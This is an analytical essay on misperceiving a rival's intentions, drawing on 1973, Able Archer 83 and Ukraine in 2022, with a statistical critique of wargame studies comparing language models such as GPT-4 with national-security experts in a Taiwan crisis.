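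The Agranat Commission criticised Israel's response to the buildup as well as its reading of it. It thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. The harm Israel would suffer if the analysts were wrong was reason enough to mobilise, even if he thought war unlikely. But the army had built its defence plans on Zeira's promise that he would always give enough warning.

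### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Headquarters sent each other messages but moved few or no troops. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces had crossed from East into West Germany on 4 November, and NATO would eventually respond with nuclear strikes. Historians disagree about the dates of the exercise. A British report from 1984 gave 2 to 11 November. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects those dates, citing a US Air Force report. Other accounts give 7 to 11 November.

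NATO was not about to attack, but some people in Moscow may have thought it was. The best-known evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled urgent telegrams from 8 or 9 November, from which he concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear war might have begun. Soviet leaders had reason to distrust exercises, because they had used one to cover the movement of troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. If they expected NATO to do the same, that was mirror imaging too, and this time it would have led to a false alarm.

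The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the fear should be taken seriously. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe at the time, later reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, a presidential advisory board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. In February 1984, a Soviet colonel wrote in the military's confidential journal that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression.

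*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) used archives from the Soviet Union's former allies and came to the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that its nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers also listened to the channel NATO would have used to order the use of nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order.

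Miles also notes that the Politburo held no emergency meeting during Able Archer, although it had held one on 2 September, a day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Its next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. The alert in Soviet forces ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviets would hardly have ended the alert then if they had feared that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike.

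Many accounts of the 1983 war scare rely on RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project for detecting a surprise nuclear attack. Miles shows that RYaN was then still mostly a research programme for computer analysis. Its designers did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. KGB stations also had to pass on alarming reports even when they did not believe them, so an alarming telegram is poor evidence that either the sender or Moscow was alarmed.

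Miles makes the stronger case about the Politburo, but his evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, and many of his witnesses were Soviet officials speaking in hindsight who would not have wanted to admit to panic. His evidence is weaker still on the air force units that went on alert. He attributes the alerts partly to a Soviet holiday on 7 November and partly to the Soviets wanting to show NATO that their forces were ready.

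Both accounts could be largely right. A Soviet air commander could have thought an attack very unlikely and still prepared for one, because being caught on the ground would have meant losing his aircraft and perhaps the war. The alert shows how Soviet commanders responded, and historians on both sides have tried to infer from it how likely those commanders thought an attack was. Perroots faced the same problem when he saw the alert. He advised against raising the readiness of US forces, which avoided a spiral whether or not the Soviet commanders were frightened.

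The months around Able Archer also show two other biases. Jervis argued that people tend to see a rival as more unified and its behaviour as more planned than it is, and to miss accidents and confusion. The Korean airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, but a senior KGB officer told his East German counterpart that the Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was on a spying mission. RYaN's indicators could lead to the same mistake. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, the arrival times of secretaries, and blood drives, any of which could have dozens of causes unrelated to a central plan.

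The other bias, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, is to explain a rival's behaviour by its character and overlook its situation. According to his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, President Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid to sway him. The American missiles about to arrive in West Germany played little part in either explanation. In his diary on 18 November, Reagan was more sympathetic and wanted to tell the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them. But he still called them paranoid, and wondered what they had that anyone would want.

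American analysts made a related mistake, according to the 1990 advisory board. They knew that the United States was not going to start a third world war and assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too. Dean Acheson had made the same assumption about NATO in 1949.

### Russia's buildup before February 2022

In the spring of 2021, Russia massed roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced that they were going home. When Russia massed troops there again that autumn, observers had a recent precedent for a bluff, much as Israel had in 1973.

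The American government concluded earlier than most that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. French intelligence disagreed. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that March that the Americans had been right. He said French analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

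French officials were right that Russia would lose a great deal by invading Ukraine, but they wrongly assumed that Putin expected those losses too, or cared as much about them as they did. American officials predicted the attack even though they overestimated the Russian army and widely expected Kyiv to fall within days. Poor prospects make an invasion less likely only if the invader is aware of them.

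Germany's position is harder to judge. In late January, the head of its foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, told Reuters that he believed Russia had not yet decided whether to attack. That may have been true at the time. But he was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road, so he evidently had not expected it that morning.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked foreign leaders and journalists on 28 January not to spread panic. He appeared to think an invasion unlikely. But in August he told the *Washington Post* that if he had prepared the public for war earlier, Ukraine would have lost 7 billion dollars a month as people and money left. He may have stayed calm in public because he thought the danger was low, because he wanted to avoid the economic damage that alarm would cause, or both. His later explanation doesn't settle the question, because it was also an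 obvious way to defend his conduct.

These governments also had different evidence. Washington could not share everything it knew about Russia's plans, and European officials remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. A French analyst who discounted an American warning may have been reasonably wary of a source that had been wrong before. A wargame that gives every participant the same scenario makes this explanation much easier to rule out.

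### Why famous failures overstate how often people are wrong

Historians study the 1973 war because Israel was surprised, but few write books about analysts who correctly identified a buildup as an exercise. Warsaw Pact intelligence watched Able Archer's predecessors in 1980 and 1981 without much alarm.

Suppose five of 100 buildups end in an attack. Analysts predict three of the five attacks and correctly dismiss 90 of the 95 harmless buildups, so they are right in 93 per cent of cases. A history of surprise attacks would include only the two attacks they missed, and its readers might think that analysts always fail. Readers who saw only the 93 per cent figure could easily overlook that the analysts missed 40 per cent of the attacks.

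Some apparent successes and failures are also hard to classify. If Dolen mobilises and Kestria then calls off its invasion, Dolen's correct warning will look like a false alarm. The May 1973 buildup may be such a case. Israeli analysts were proud of calling it an exercise, but the CIA essay describes it as an Egyptian attack that negotiations had seemingly averted.

To find out how often analysts are right, researchers have to collect their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, using 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability. One forecast was a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within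 six months. Outside experts then checked what had happened.

The analysts did very well, putting events on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. The area under the curve was also 0.94, meaning that if someone picked at random one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94 per cent of the time. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior ones 0.909.

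The analysts erred mostly by being underconfident in their probabilities. Events they called 75 per cent likely happened more often than that, and the best correction changed 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10. They were more underconfident about difficult questions and those most important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn to be cautious because they must defend their work to managers and ministers. The national security officials Jeffrey Friedman studied were overconfident, so neither result applies to experts in general.

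This record is weaker evidence about ambiguous buildups than the headline figure suggests. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that the events happened about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time, whereas surprise attacks are rare. They also started with 3,881 judgments and left most of them out. About a quarter were explanations of events rather than forecasts, and a judgment about what Kestria's brigades are for belongs in that group. They also dropped about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. When they put these back with intermediate scores, the average error rose only a little, from 0.074 to 0.090, on a scale where always stating the average rate would have scored 0.240. That is reassuring about the forecasts, but these scores don't measure how well the analysts explained intentions.

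### Experiments on hawkish judgment

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon reviewed the psychological biases that researchers had documented and argued that these mostly push leaders towards suspicion and confrontation rather than trust and compromise. The biases included the fundamental attribution error, overconfidence about winning and the illusion of control.

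In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. If Kestria offered to pull its brigades back 20 kilometres, ministers in Dolen might trust the offer less than if a neutral country had proposed the same withdrawal.

Kahneman and Renshon also used a standard example in which people can either lose 890 dollars for certain or take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of losing nothing. Most take the gamble, although it costs 900 dollars on average. By analogy, a leader losing a war may fight on in the hope of avoiding any loss.

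This second result is about how people respond to a rival rather than how they read its intentions. A leader who gambles to avoid a loss may understand those intentions perfectly. Overconfidence about winning also concerns strength and luck, not what the rival wants. Only a few of the listed biases, such as the attribution error and reactive devaluation, would lead people to see hostile intentions where there are none.

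Biases can also make people underestimate a threat. Israel in 1973 and France in 2022 missed a warning because they thought an attack would make no sense for the attacker. Kahneman and Renshon accepted that hawks are sometimes right, and their argument allows for this, but it depends on which biases one counts. A list of biases drawn from cases of surprise attack would probably include more that lead to complacency.

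*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, 2022) found in three large experiments that groups were about as biased as individuals. The experiments tested for reactive devaluation (valuing an offer less because an adversary made it), taking risks to avoid losses, and a tendency to see harmful actions as intentional. Giving groups a leader or more diverse members did not help much. The participants were not ministers, but the result is a good reason not to assume that cabinet members will correct each other's biases by discussing a decision.

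The experiments in *The Damocles Delusion* suggest that feeling powerful also makes people see more threat. In US foreign policy documents from the Cold War, language expressing American power went together with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. But officials may have talked up American strength because they felt threatened, so the experiments are better evidence about which caused the other.

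### What leaders and intelligence services pay attention to

Two people can draw different conclusions about Kestria because they look at different parts of the file. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She compared several kinds of evidence available to them, including the rival's weapons, military doctrine and costly actions, and used archives to trace which kinds officials cited when they changed their minds.

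Intelligence organisations relied heavily on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Leaders relied more on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and on actions that fitted what they already believed. Reagan became less suspicious of Soviet intentions as he got to know Mikhail Gorbachev, while US intelligence kept watching the Soviet arsenal.

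Leaders in the same government also disagreed about which actions mattered. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, became convinced of hostile Soviet intentions during the fighting in the Horn of Africa in 1978. Carter changed his mind sharply only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, remained less suspicious than either of them.

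Yarhi-Milo's findings rest on three cases, and archives record the reasons officials gave, which may not be their real reasons. Still, the findings give researchers a specific pattern to look for. A player acting as Kestria's neighbour might respond strongly to a warm conversation with Kestria's president, while a player acting as an intelligence analyst might barely revise their assessment unless the number of brigades changes.

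### Whether it helps to take the rival's point of view

If mirror imaging and the attribution error come from ignoring the other side's point of view, asking people to consider it should reduce them. *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested this idea with survey experiments on the public in the United States and China. People in both countries tended to think in ways that feed the security dilemma. Asking them to take the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had hoped, and could backfire when people felt that their country's identity or goals were under threat.

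This makes sense if people's prior beliefs shape what they imagine the rival is thinking. A minister who believes that Kestria is frightened will imagine its generals looking nervously at Dolen's army. Another minister may take Kestria's perspective just as seriously but believe that it wants to conquer Dolen. He will imagine the generals planning the invasion in detail, and may become more alarmed as a result.

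In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of behavioural research for American policymakers, Abbe (2026) also warns that empathy and perspective-taking carry risks as remedies for misperception. Her review covers similarities and differences in how Americans and Chinese perceive their surroundings and other people's points of view. Results from American experts are therefore a baseline only for American experts, and Chinese officers given the same file might make different mistakes.

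Many of these experiments used ordinary people, while wargames are usually about officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and the public the same treatment. He found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. He also found, in 12 rounds of surveys covering 43 years, that many differences between elite and public opinion on foreign policy came from elites' characteristics, such as education or gender, rather than their expertise.

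Elites and the public could still start from different estimates, with one group putting the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and the other at 50, even if they respond equally to a change of wording. Experiments on the public are a reasonable guide to the direction and size of such a shift, but a poor guide to experts' initial estimates. Few of Kertzer's comparisons involved reading a detailed intelligence file, where years of experience with an army might matter more.

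### Human patterns to test in language models

Each of the human patterns suggests a change to the Kestria file that would test for it in both experts and models.

| Human pattern | Change to the file | Result that would match the pattern | Main evidence in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting evidence to expectations | Put the reassuring reports first or last | The same reports lead to a lower estimate when the reassuring ones come first | Israel in 1973; the blurred photographs |
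| Seeing too much planning | Add a Kestrian drone that crosses the border after a documented navigation fault | The estimate rises almost as much as for a deliberate flight | The Korean airliner in 1983 |
| Blaming character | Say that Dolen deployed new missiles a month before the buildup | Readers still explain the buildup by Kestria's aggressiveness | American views of the Soviets in 1983; experiments |
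| Mirror imaging | Say that Kestria's president would gain at home even from a lost war | The estimate hardly changes | The United States in 1973; possibly France in 2022 |
| Distrusting a rival's offers | Attribute the same withdrawal plan to Kestria or to a neutral state | Readers trust the plan less when it comes from Kestria | Experiments |
| Feeling powerful | Describe Dolen as the stronger side | The perceived threat rises | Experiments; Cold War documents |

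The order of the reports should make no difference if readers know that it carries no information. In other rows, the facts may justify a different judgment. A plan from a rival may deserve less trust than one from a neutral state, because the rival might use it to deceive. A stronger Dolen might be a less attractive target, or it might frighten Kestria into striking first. For these rows, the designers have to decide in advance how large a change the facts would justify, or compare models with experts without calling either biased.

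The patterns that rest mainly on history are also less secure than those from experiments, because nobody can rerun October 1973 without the three earlier drills to see whether Zeira would have reached a different conclusion. If neither the experts nor the model show one of these patterns in a matched wargame, the experiment has failed to produce the error in anyone, so it doesn't show that the model avoids an error humans make.

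Language models' training text almost certainly includes many accounts of these cases. A file about a desert state that masses troops along a canal for the fourth time could lead a model to recall the Yom Kippur War and predict an attack, regardless of how it reads unfamiliar evidence. Experts also know this history. Using invented countries helps only if the designers also change the details that identify the original case. They should also include files in which the fourth exercise really is an exercise.

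## The Stanford and Hoover game: 214 experts and three models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and four colleagues at Stanford University, home of the Hoover Institution, gave 214 national-security experts and three language models the same fictional crisis over Taiwan. The experts had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or universities, and played in 48 teams. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all released by OpenAI by mid-2024. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the results may not hold for current models.

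The players acted as senior American officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who had to advise the president. Human teams discussed the crisis and filled in a form. In a single run, a model wrote a discussion between six officials and then filled in the same form. The researchers drew the simulated officials' ages, genders and careers from a survey of the real players. They ran 80 games for each version of the instructions, with ten simulated teams in each of eight versions of the crisis.

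The Hoover archive's entry by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, appears to describe the same game and dates it from August 2023 to November 2024. George Mason University customised the Stanford game for its own exercise, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024). The peer-reviewed version of *Human vs. Machine* came out in October 2024, when the researchers had data from only 107 experts in 21 teams and had not yet tested GPT-4o.

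### From a standoff to a shooting

The game has two moves. It opens in 2026, after the United States has promised Taiwan new missiles and artillery that would need up to 1,000 American advisers on the island. China responds with a huge exercise that looks like a rehearsal for a landing. The United States sends a carrier group towards the strait and describes its activity as a routine exercise. Chinese coastguard ships and maritime militia, which are civilian boats working for the military, crowd the American ships. Militiamen shoot at an American helicopter but miss, and the American commander doesn't return fire.

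Both sides' preparations are ambiguous at this point. The Chinese exercise could be practice for an invasion, a protest against the arms sale or both, and Beijing could have similar doubts about the carriers. Players used a form to give orders on opening fire and on using a new AI system that can pick targets and shoot at them by itself, but the form had no question about what they thought China was doing. The seven options ranged from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. The researchers varied how accurate the system had been in testing and how well its crew had trained.

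Whatever the players recommended, by move two the AI system on an American destroyer has fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's working definition, players' decisions in a wargame affect events, so the Stanford game only partly qualifies. But the fixed script makes the results easier to compare, because every team faces the same second move.

The players then chose from 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, a draft and an attack. Before they chose, they read one of two reports about China's reaction, picked at random:

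| | "Revisionist" China | "Status quo" China |
|---|---|---|
| **What its leaders want** | Xi Jinping has told a secret meeting that the time is ripe to reunite the motherland | The foreign ministry is outraged but calls for calm |
| **What it claims** | The seas around Taiwan are Chinese internal waters, and China will regulate all flights to and from the island | Other countries should stay out of parts of the East China Sea and the Taiwan Strait during exercises |
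| **What its forces are doing** | They are moving to establish control over Taiwan's airspace | They will soon hold major live-fire exercises, but US intelligence sees no new deployments, and militia and coastguard vessels have left the carrier group's vicinity |

China's posture, as the researchers called this treatment, changed the choices of the experts and of all three models.

### Why the posture treatment barely tests ambiguity

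The revisionist report largely reveals China's intentions. Suppose a player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China will soon try to take Taiwan. If American spies would hear of a speech like Xi's before half of all attempts, and in only one in 100 cases when no attempt followed, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the player's estimate should rise to about 85 per cent. The field hospitals behind Kestria's brigades had a ratio of 1.2 and should have raised the estimate of Dolen's foreign minister by about two percentage points. A player who understands what Xi's speech means may still be bad at interpreting weaker evidence such as field hospitals.

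The speech isn't proof, because Xi might be trying to please his party or the source might be lying. The status quo report leaves more room for doubt, because large exercises in a closed-off area could be cover for an attack, as Egypt's exercise was in 1973. The lack of new deployments counts against that. The report is also a little confusing, since the militia and coastguard have gone but China's maritime forces are still operating close to the carrier group. The remaining forces may be the navy. Every team with this report received all of these details together, so we can't tell from the results which of them reassured anyone.

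The two reports also differ in what China does. In the revisionist report, China is already taking control of Taiwan's airspace, and the Americans must accept or oppose this even if they are sure China will go no further. Two teams could therefore agree about Xi's long-term plans and still choose different responses.

A harder test would include the live-fire exercises in both reports and leave out the speech and the airspace claim. The reports might then differ only in whether landing ships had left port. If players had also stated the probability of an attack, the Stanford designers could have counted false alarms and missed warnings, since they had decided what China wanted.

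The players' written answers may give some clues to their beliefs, because the form also asked them to describe their plan and the outcome they wanted. The quantitative comparison in *Human vs. Machine* uses only the boxes they ticked. It reports that posture affected each group, but does not give the size of the effect or list the human choices separately for each posture. The researchers say their code and data are on GitHub, except for details that could identify players, so readers should be able to calculate the effect sizes.

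### Choices that matched and choices that didn't

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference in how often they chose an action was not statistically significant, which is a much weaker claim than that they chose it equally often. If half of the expert teams chose an action and a model chose it in 65 per cent of its games, a comparison of 48 teams with 80 games would miss that difference about six times in ten. An action that hardly anyone chose also counts as a match, and "Invade/Attack" may well have been such an action.

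In the peer-reviewed version of *Human vs. Machine*, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. The number of matches later rose as more human teams played, even though a larger sample should make real differences easier to detect. This suggests that some of the early differences came from the particular 21 teams who had played by then.

The researchers also plotted all the games on a two-dimensional map of the 21 choices. Experts and models overlapped, while games with random answers lay elsewhere. Differing from random answers is an easy test to pass, because almost anyone who had read the briefing would do so.

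Equal counts of matching actions can hide the most important differences. In move one, the models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. They also favoured the AI weapon more. GPT-3.5 leaned towards letting it fire automatically, while GPT-4 preferred to let it choose targets and have a human fire. The researchers concluded that the models were more ready to escalate in this move. That is a reasonable description of automatic fire, but a player may hand targeting to a machine because they trust it or worry about the exhausted crews in the briefing, so that choice is weak evidence of how the player reads China.

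In move two, the models chose more often than the experts to increase domestic arms production, which sounds hawkish, but also to offer economic incentives. The researchers found no clear pattern of greater or lesser escalation.

In another experiment, the models' orders changed even though the evidence about China stayed the same. The human players always saw three priorities from the president, in this order: protect American service members' lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. The researchers ran the models with and without these priorities. With them included, GPT-3.5 ordered fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon 24 points less often. The priorities contained no news about China, so the models were probably reacting to the importance of American lives and not to a greater Chinese threat,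 though an observer who saw only the orders could not tell the difference.

### What the aggression score counts

The researchers labelled each of the 21 actions aggressive or de-escalatory to compare the groups overall. They subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones and adjusted the result for the number of actions. They admit that the labels are subjective but argue that this matters less when the score is used only to compare players.

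The labels for move two are poorly suited to a player who is unsure what China wants. Twelve of the 14 options count as aggressive, and only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. The options labeled aggressive include gathering foreign intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter", though an uncertain player might sensibly choose both.

A cautious team can get a higher aggression score than one that invades. Suppose one team deters, negotiates and gathers intelligence at home and abroad. Negotiating counts as de-escalatory and the other three actions count as aggressive, so the team scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A team that invades and opens talks at the same time has one action of each kind and scores 0.

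Comparing players with one another doesn't solve this, because they may differ in the very actions that are mislabeled. GPT-4 chose to defend 42 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, to conduct cyber operations 31 points more often, and to gather domestic and foreign intelligence 25 and 15 points more often. GPT-3.5 chose a draft 52 points more often. Based on these differences alone, the labels would count about 0.6 more aggressive actions per game for GPT-4 in move two. But the researchers thought GPT-3.5 was the more violent of the two, and it did order fire at Chinese vessels 23 points more often in move one.

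They used the same labels to check whether teams that had been aggressive in move one were more likely to be aggressive in move two:

| Players | Actions matching the experts | Aggressive in move two, given aggression in move one | Aggressive in move two, given de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
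| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The reported percentages may not measure how an early choice to de-escalate affected later aggression. They seem to show that it made aggression less likely for the experts and every model, with GPT-4 closest to the experts. But the experts' 94 and 65 per cent correspond to 45 and 31 of all 48 teams, and the 90.5 and 66.7 per cent in the peer-reviewed version of *Human vs. Machine* correspond to 19 and 14 of all 21 teams. A conditional probability should divide only by the teams that had made the relevant choice in move one. Dividing by all the teams would be correct for both percentages only if every team had made both kinds of choice, and then the two percentages would have to be equal.

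The numbers would make sense if each were the share of all teams that made both choices. The last column would then mostly show how many teams chose anything de-escalatory in move one, and the gap between the columns would be weak evidence about consistency. Nearly all the teams did something aggressive in move two, which is hard to avoid when 12 of the 14 options are aggressive.

The Stanford models were significantly more aggressive than the experts in some of their choices in move one, but not in move two. On the aggression score, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were below the experts until the researchers had them write a discussion first. Later summaries simplify this result. *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Kenneth Payne had models play nuclear crises against each other, describes the Stanford models as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

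The models ignored the traits of the players on their own side. All three responded to China's posture, which was the only characteristic of the opponent that the researchers varied. Payne's summary, however, also describes the models as unable to account for differences in the opponent's characteristics.

### Six officials who hardly disagree

The officials in the simulated discussions seldom disagreed. *Human vs. Machine* calls this a "farcical harmony". Each official usually spoke once, named a preferred option and agreed with whoever had spoken before. When they did argue, it was mainly about the accuracy of the AI weapon. Instructions to disagree more made no difference.

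In one of the published GPT-3.5 discussions, the deputy secretary of defense proposes that ships hold fire unless fired upon and that the AI pick targets for a human to shoot. All five colleagues endorse this. In another, the chair concludes in favour of combining AI and human targeting. The completed form contains human targeting and an order to hold fire, but no AI targeting.

GPT-4's officials argue slightly more. One wants automatic fire, and another warns that it could start a war by accident. In a different game, the deputy intelligence director raises one side of the security dilemma, asking the others to watch for signs that China is mistaking America's defensive posture for an offensive one. Nobody in the six published excerpts asks whether the Americans might be making the same mistake about China. The excerpts cover only the choice of orders in move one, so the question may have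 come up elsewhere.

One program wrote all six parts, which may explain much of the agreement among them. The researchers say it is unclear whether role-playing individuals would work better. They also judged the discussions by reading them and did not count disagreements, so it is unknown how large the gap between models and experts is.

The models either answered without any discussion or first wrote up to three passages of discussion, each about 350 words long. With more discussion, the aggression scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rose towards the experts' level, while GPT-4o's rose past it. All three models also selected more options, which took them further from the experts.

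These two changes may be connected. A player who ticks four boxes at random in move two will choose, on average, 2.9 more aggressive actions than de-escalatory ones, and a player who ticks seven will choose five more. Unless the score is divided by the number of boxes ticked, a longer discussion could therefore make a model look more aggressive just by raising more options for it to tick. This can't be the whole explanation, because longer discussions also made some passive orders in move one less likely, such as holding fire at all costs.

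The researchers chose the longest discussions for their main comparison with the experts after seeing how discussion length affected the models. The similarity in aggression between the experts and GPT-4 is partly a result of that choice, because GPT-4 would have given less aggressive advice if asked for its decision directly.

The researchers had also wondered whether the models picked their answers first and then wrote a discussion to fit. The effect of discussion length is evidence against this, since an answer picked in advance would not change with a longer discussion. But it doesn't show that the officials' arguments changed the answers. The researchers could test that by having the models write 1,050 words on an unrelated topic, such as the weather, before they decide.

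### Pacifists and sociopaths

Wargame designers care who plays because a retired general and a career diplomat may handle the same crisis differently. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers varied the simulated players' ages, genders or professional backgrounds. Describing the officials on a team as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference in either move, for any of the models.

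Comparing two sets of 80 games gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points in how often players choose an action. The researchers could therefore have missed a small change in the models' choices when they were cast as pacifists. But real pacifists and real sociopaths would presumably differ by much more than 22 points on whether to fire at Chinese vessels.

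The result applies to this way of giving a model a personality. One model had to simulate a whole team as accurately as possible, and its instructions included the team members' personalities alongside their job titles and a long briefing. The model may have given more weight to what a deputy secretary of defense usually says than to the personalities. It might have behaved very differently if told that it was itself a pacifist.

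The three models therefore reacted to evidence about China, at least when it was as plain as a speech by Xi, but hardly at all to descriptions of who they were supposed to be. A researcher could learn something from such a model about how a typical team responds to a new report, but not about what happens when a hawk replaces a dove.

### How large an effect 48 teams can detect

Posture affected both experts and models, but the experiment was far too small to show whether it affected them equally. The calculation is simplest for a single action, such as choosing to defend. Assume that 24 expert teams read each report about China and that about half of all teams choose the action. The standard error of the difference between the two groups of experts is

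√(0.25/24 + 0.25/24) = 0.144, or 14.4 percentage points

For the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true effect has to be about 40 percentage points, or 2.8 times the standard error. If 40 per cent of expert teams chose "Defend" when facing a status quo China and 60 per cent did when facing a revisionist China, that 20-point difference would probably not be statistically significant.

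To show that a model reacts to posture more than experts do, researchers have to compare the two shifts. The model played 40 games with each report, which adds its own uncertainty:

√(0.25/24 + 0.25/24 + 0.25/40 + 0.25/40) = 0.183, or 18.3 points

For the experiment to detect a difference, the model's shift would now have to exceed the experts' by about 51 points. If the experts moved by 20 points, the model would have to move by 71. Even if GPT-4 had reacted to Xi's speech twice or half as strongly as the experts, the experiment would most likely have found no difference.

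Running the model a million times would lower the smallest detectable gap only from 51 points to 40, because most of the uncertainty comes from the experts. Even with unlimited model runs, detecting a 20-point gap would take about 196 expert teams, or nearly 900 people at the Stanford game's average of four or five players per team.

The researchers may have detected the effect of posture on the experts by combining several actions into one score, which could be more sensitive than a measure of any single action. Experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. An estimate of the experts' posture effect from the public data will therefore probably be larger than the true effect.

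The weapon accuracy results show how sample size can make people and models appear to differ. In the peer-reviewed version of *Human vs. Machine*, accuracy affected both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the experts showed a tendency in the same direction but no clear effect. By the same calculation, accuracy would have to change the choice of an action by about 61 points to be detected with 21 expert teams, but by only 31 points with 80 simulated games. If accuracy had changed everyone's choices by 45 points, the study would usually have detected the effect in the models but not in the experts.

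### Students and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), used graduate students instead of experts. The students had played four simulations in class, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same reading material and options as the students.

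In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as if the models had chosen at random (17 to 33 per cent, because each decision had three to six options).

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops, but the difference may have a simpler explanation. The students heard and discussed the results of round one before choosing again, whereas under the published instructions the model had to answer for both rounds at once. Unless the attached files described those results, the models chose without information that the students had. One model also decided for every country in a simulation, while each group of students played only one country.

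The models' choices became significantly more severe between the rounds, according to ratings that instructors had assigned to each option. Yet their explanations often emphasized stability and cooperation. About a third relied mainly on de-escalation and strategic stability, and few made an openly adversarial argument. This resembles the politeness of the officials in the Stanford game, although here the models were explaining their own choices rather than writing a conversation. GPT-4o classified the explanations, and people checked only some of its classifications.

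The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models read China differently from the students, because they didn't vary China's intentions or ask what the players believed. They also had only one group's choice to compare for each country, so they couldn't tell how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. A 33 per cent match would look much better if two groups of students agreed only 40 per cent of the time.

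### Grudges, forgetfulness and other human quirks

Even a model that chose like the average expert might be a poor substitute for a human player. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as a professional does. In this kind of game, players propose actions in their own words and argue about whether those actions would work. Cohen thinks the purpose is to study how people make decisions, so the result matters less than how players reach it.

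Human players bring motives to a game that its designer never wrote down. One player has a grudge against the organiser, and another would rather cooperate with a friend. People also forget half of the briefing, and even a well-informed analyst knows much less than a model has read. Cohen argues that these apparent flaws make games more useful, because officials in a real crisis have them too.

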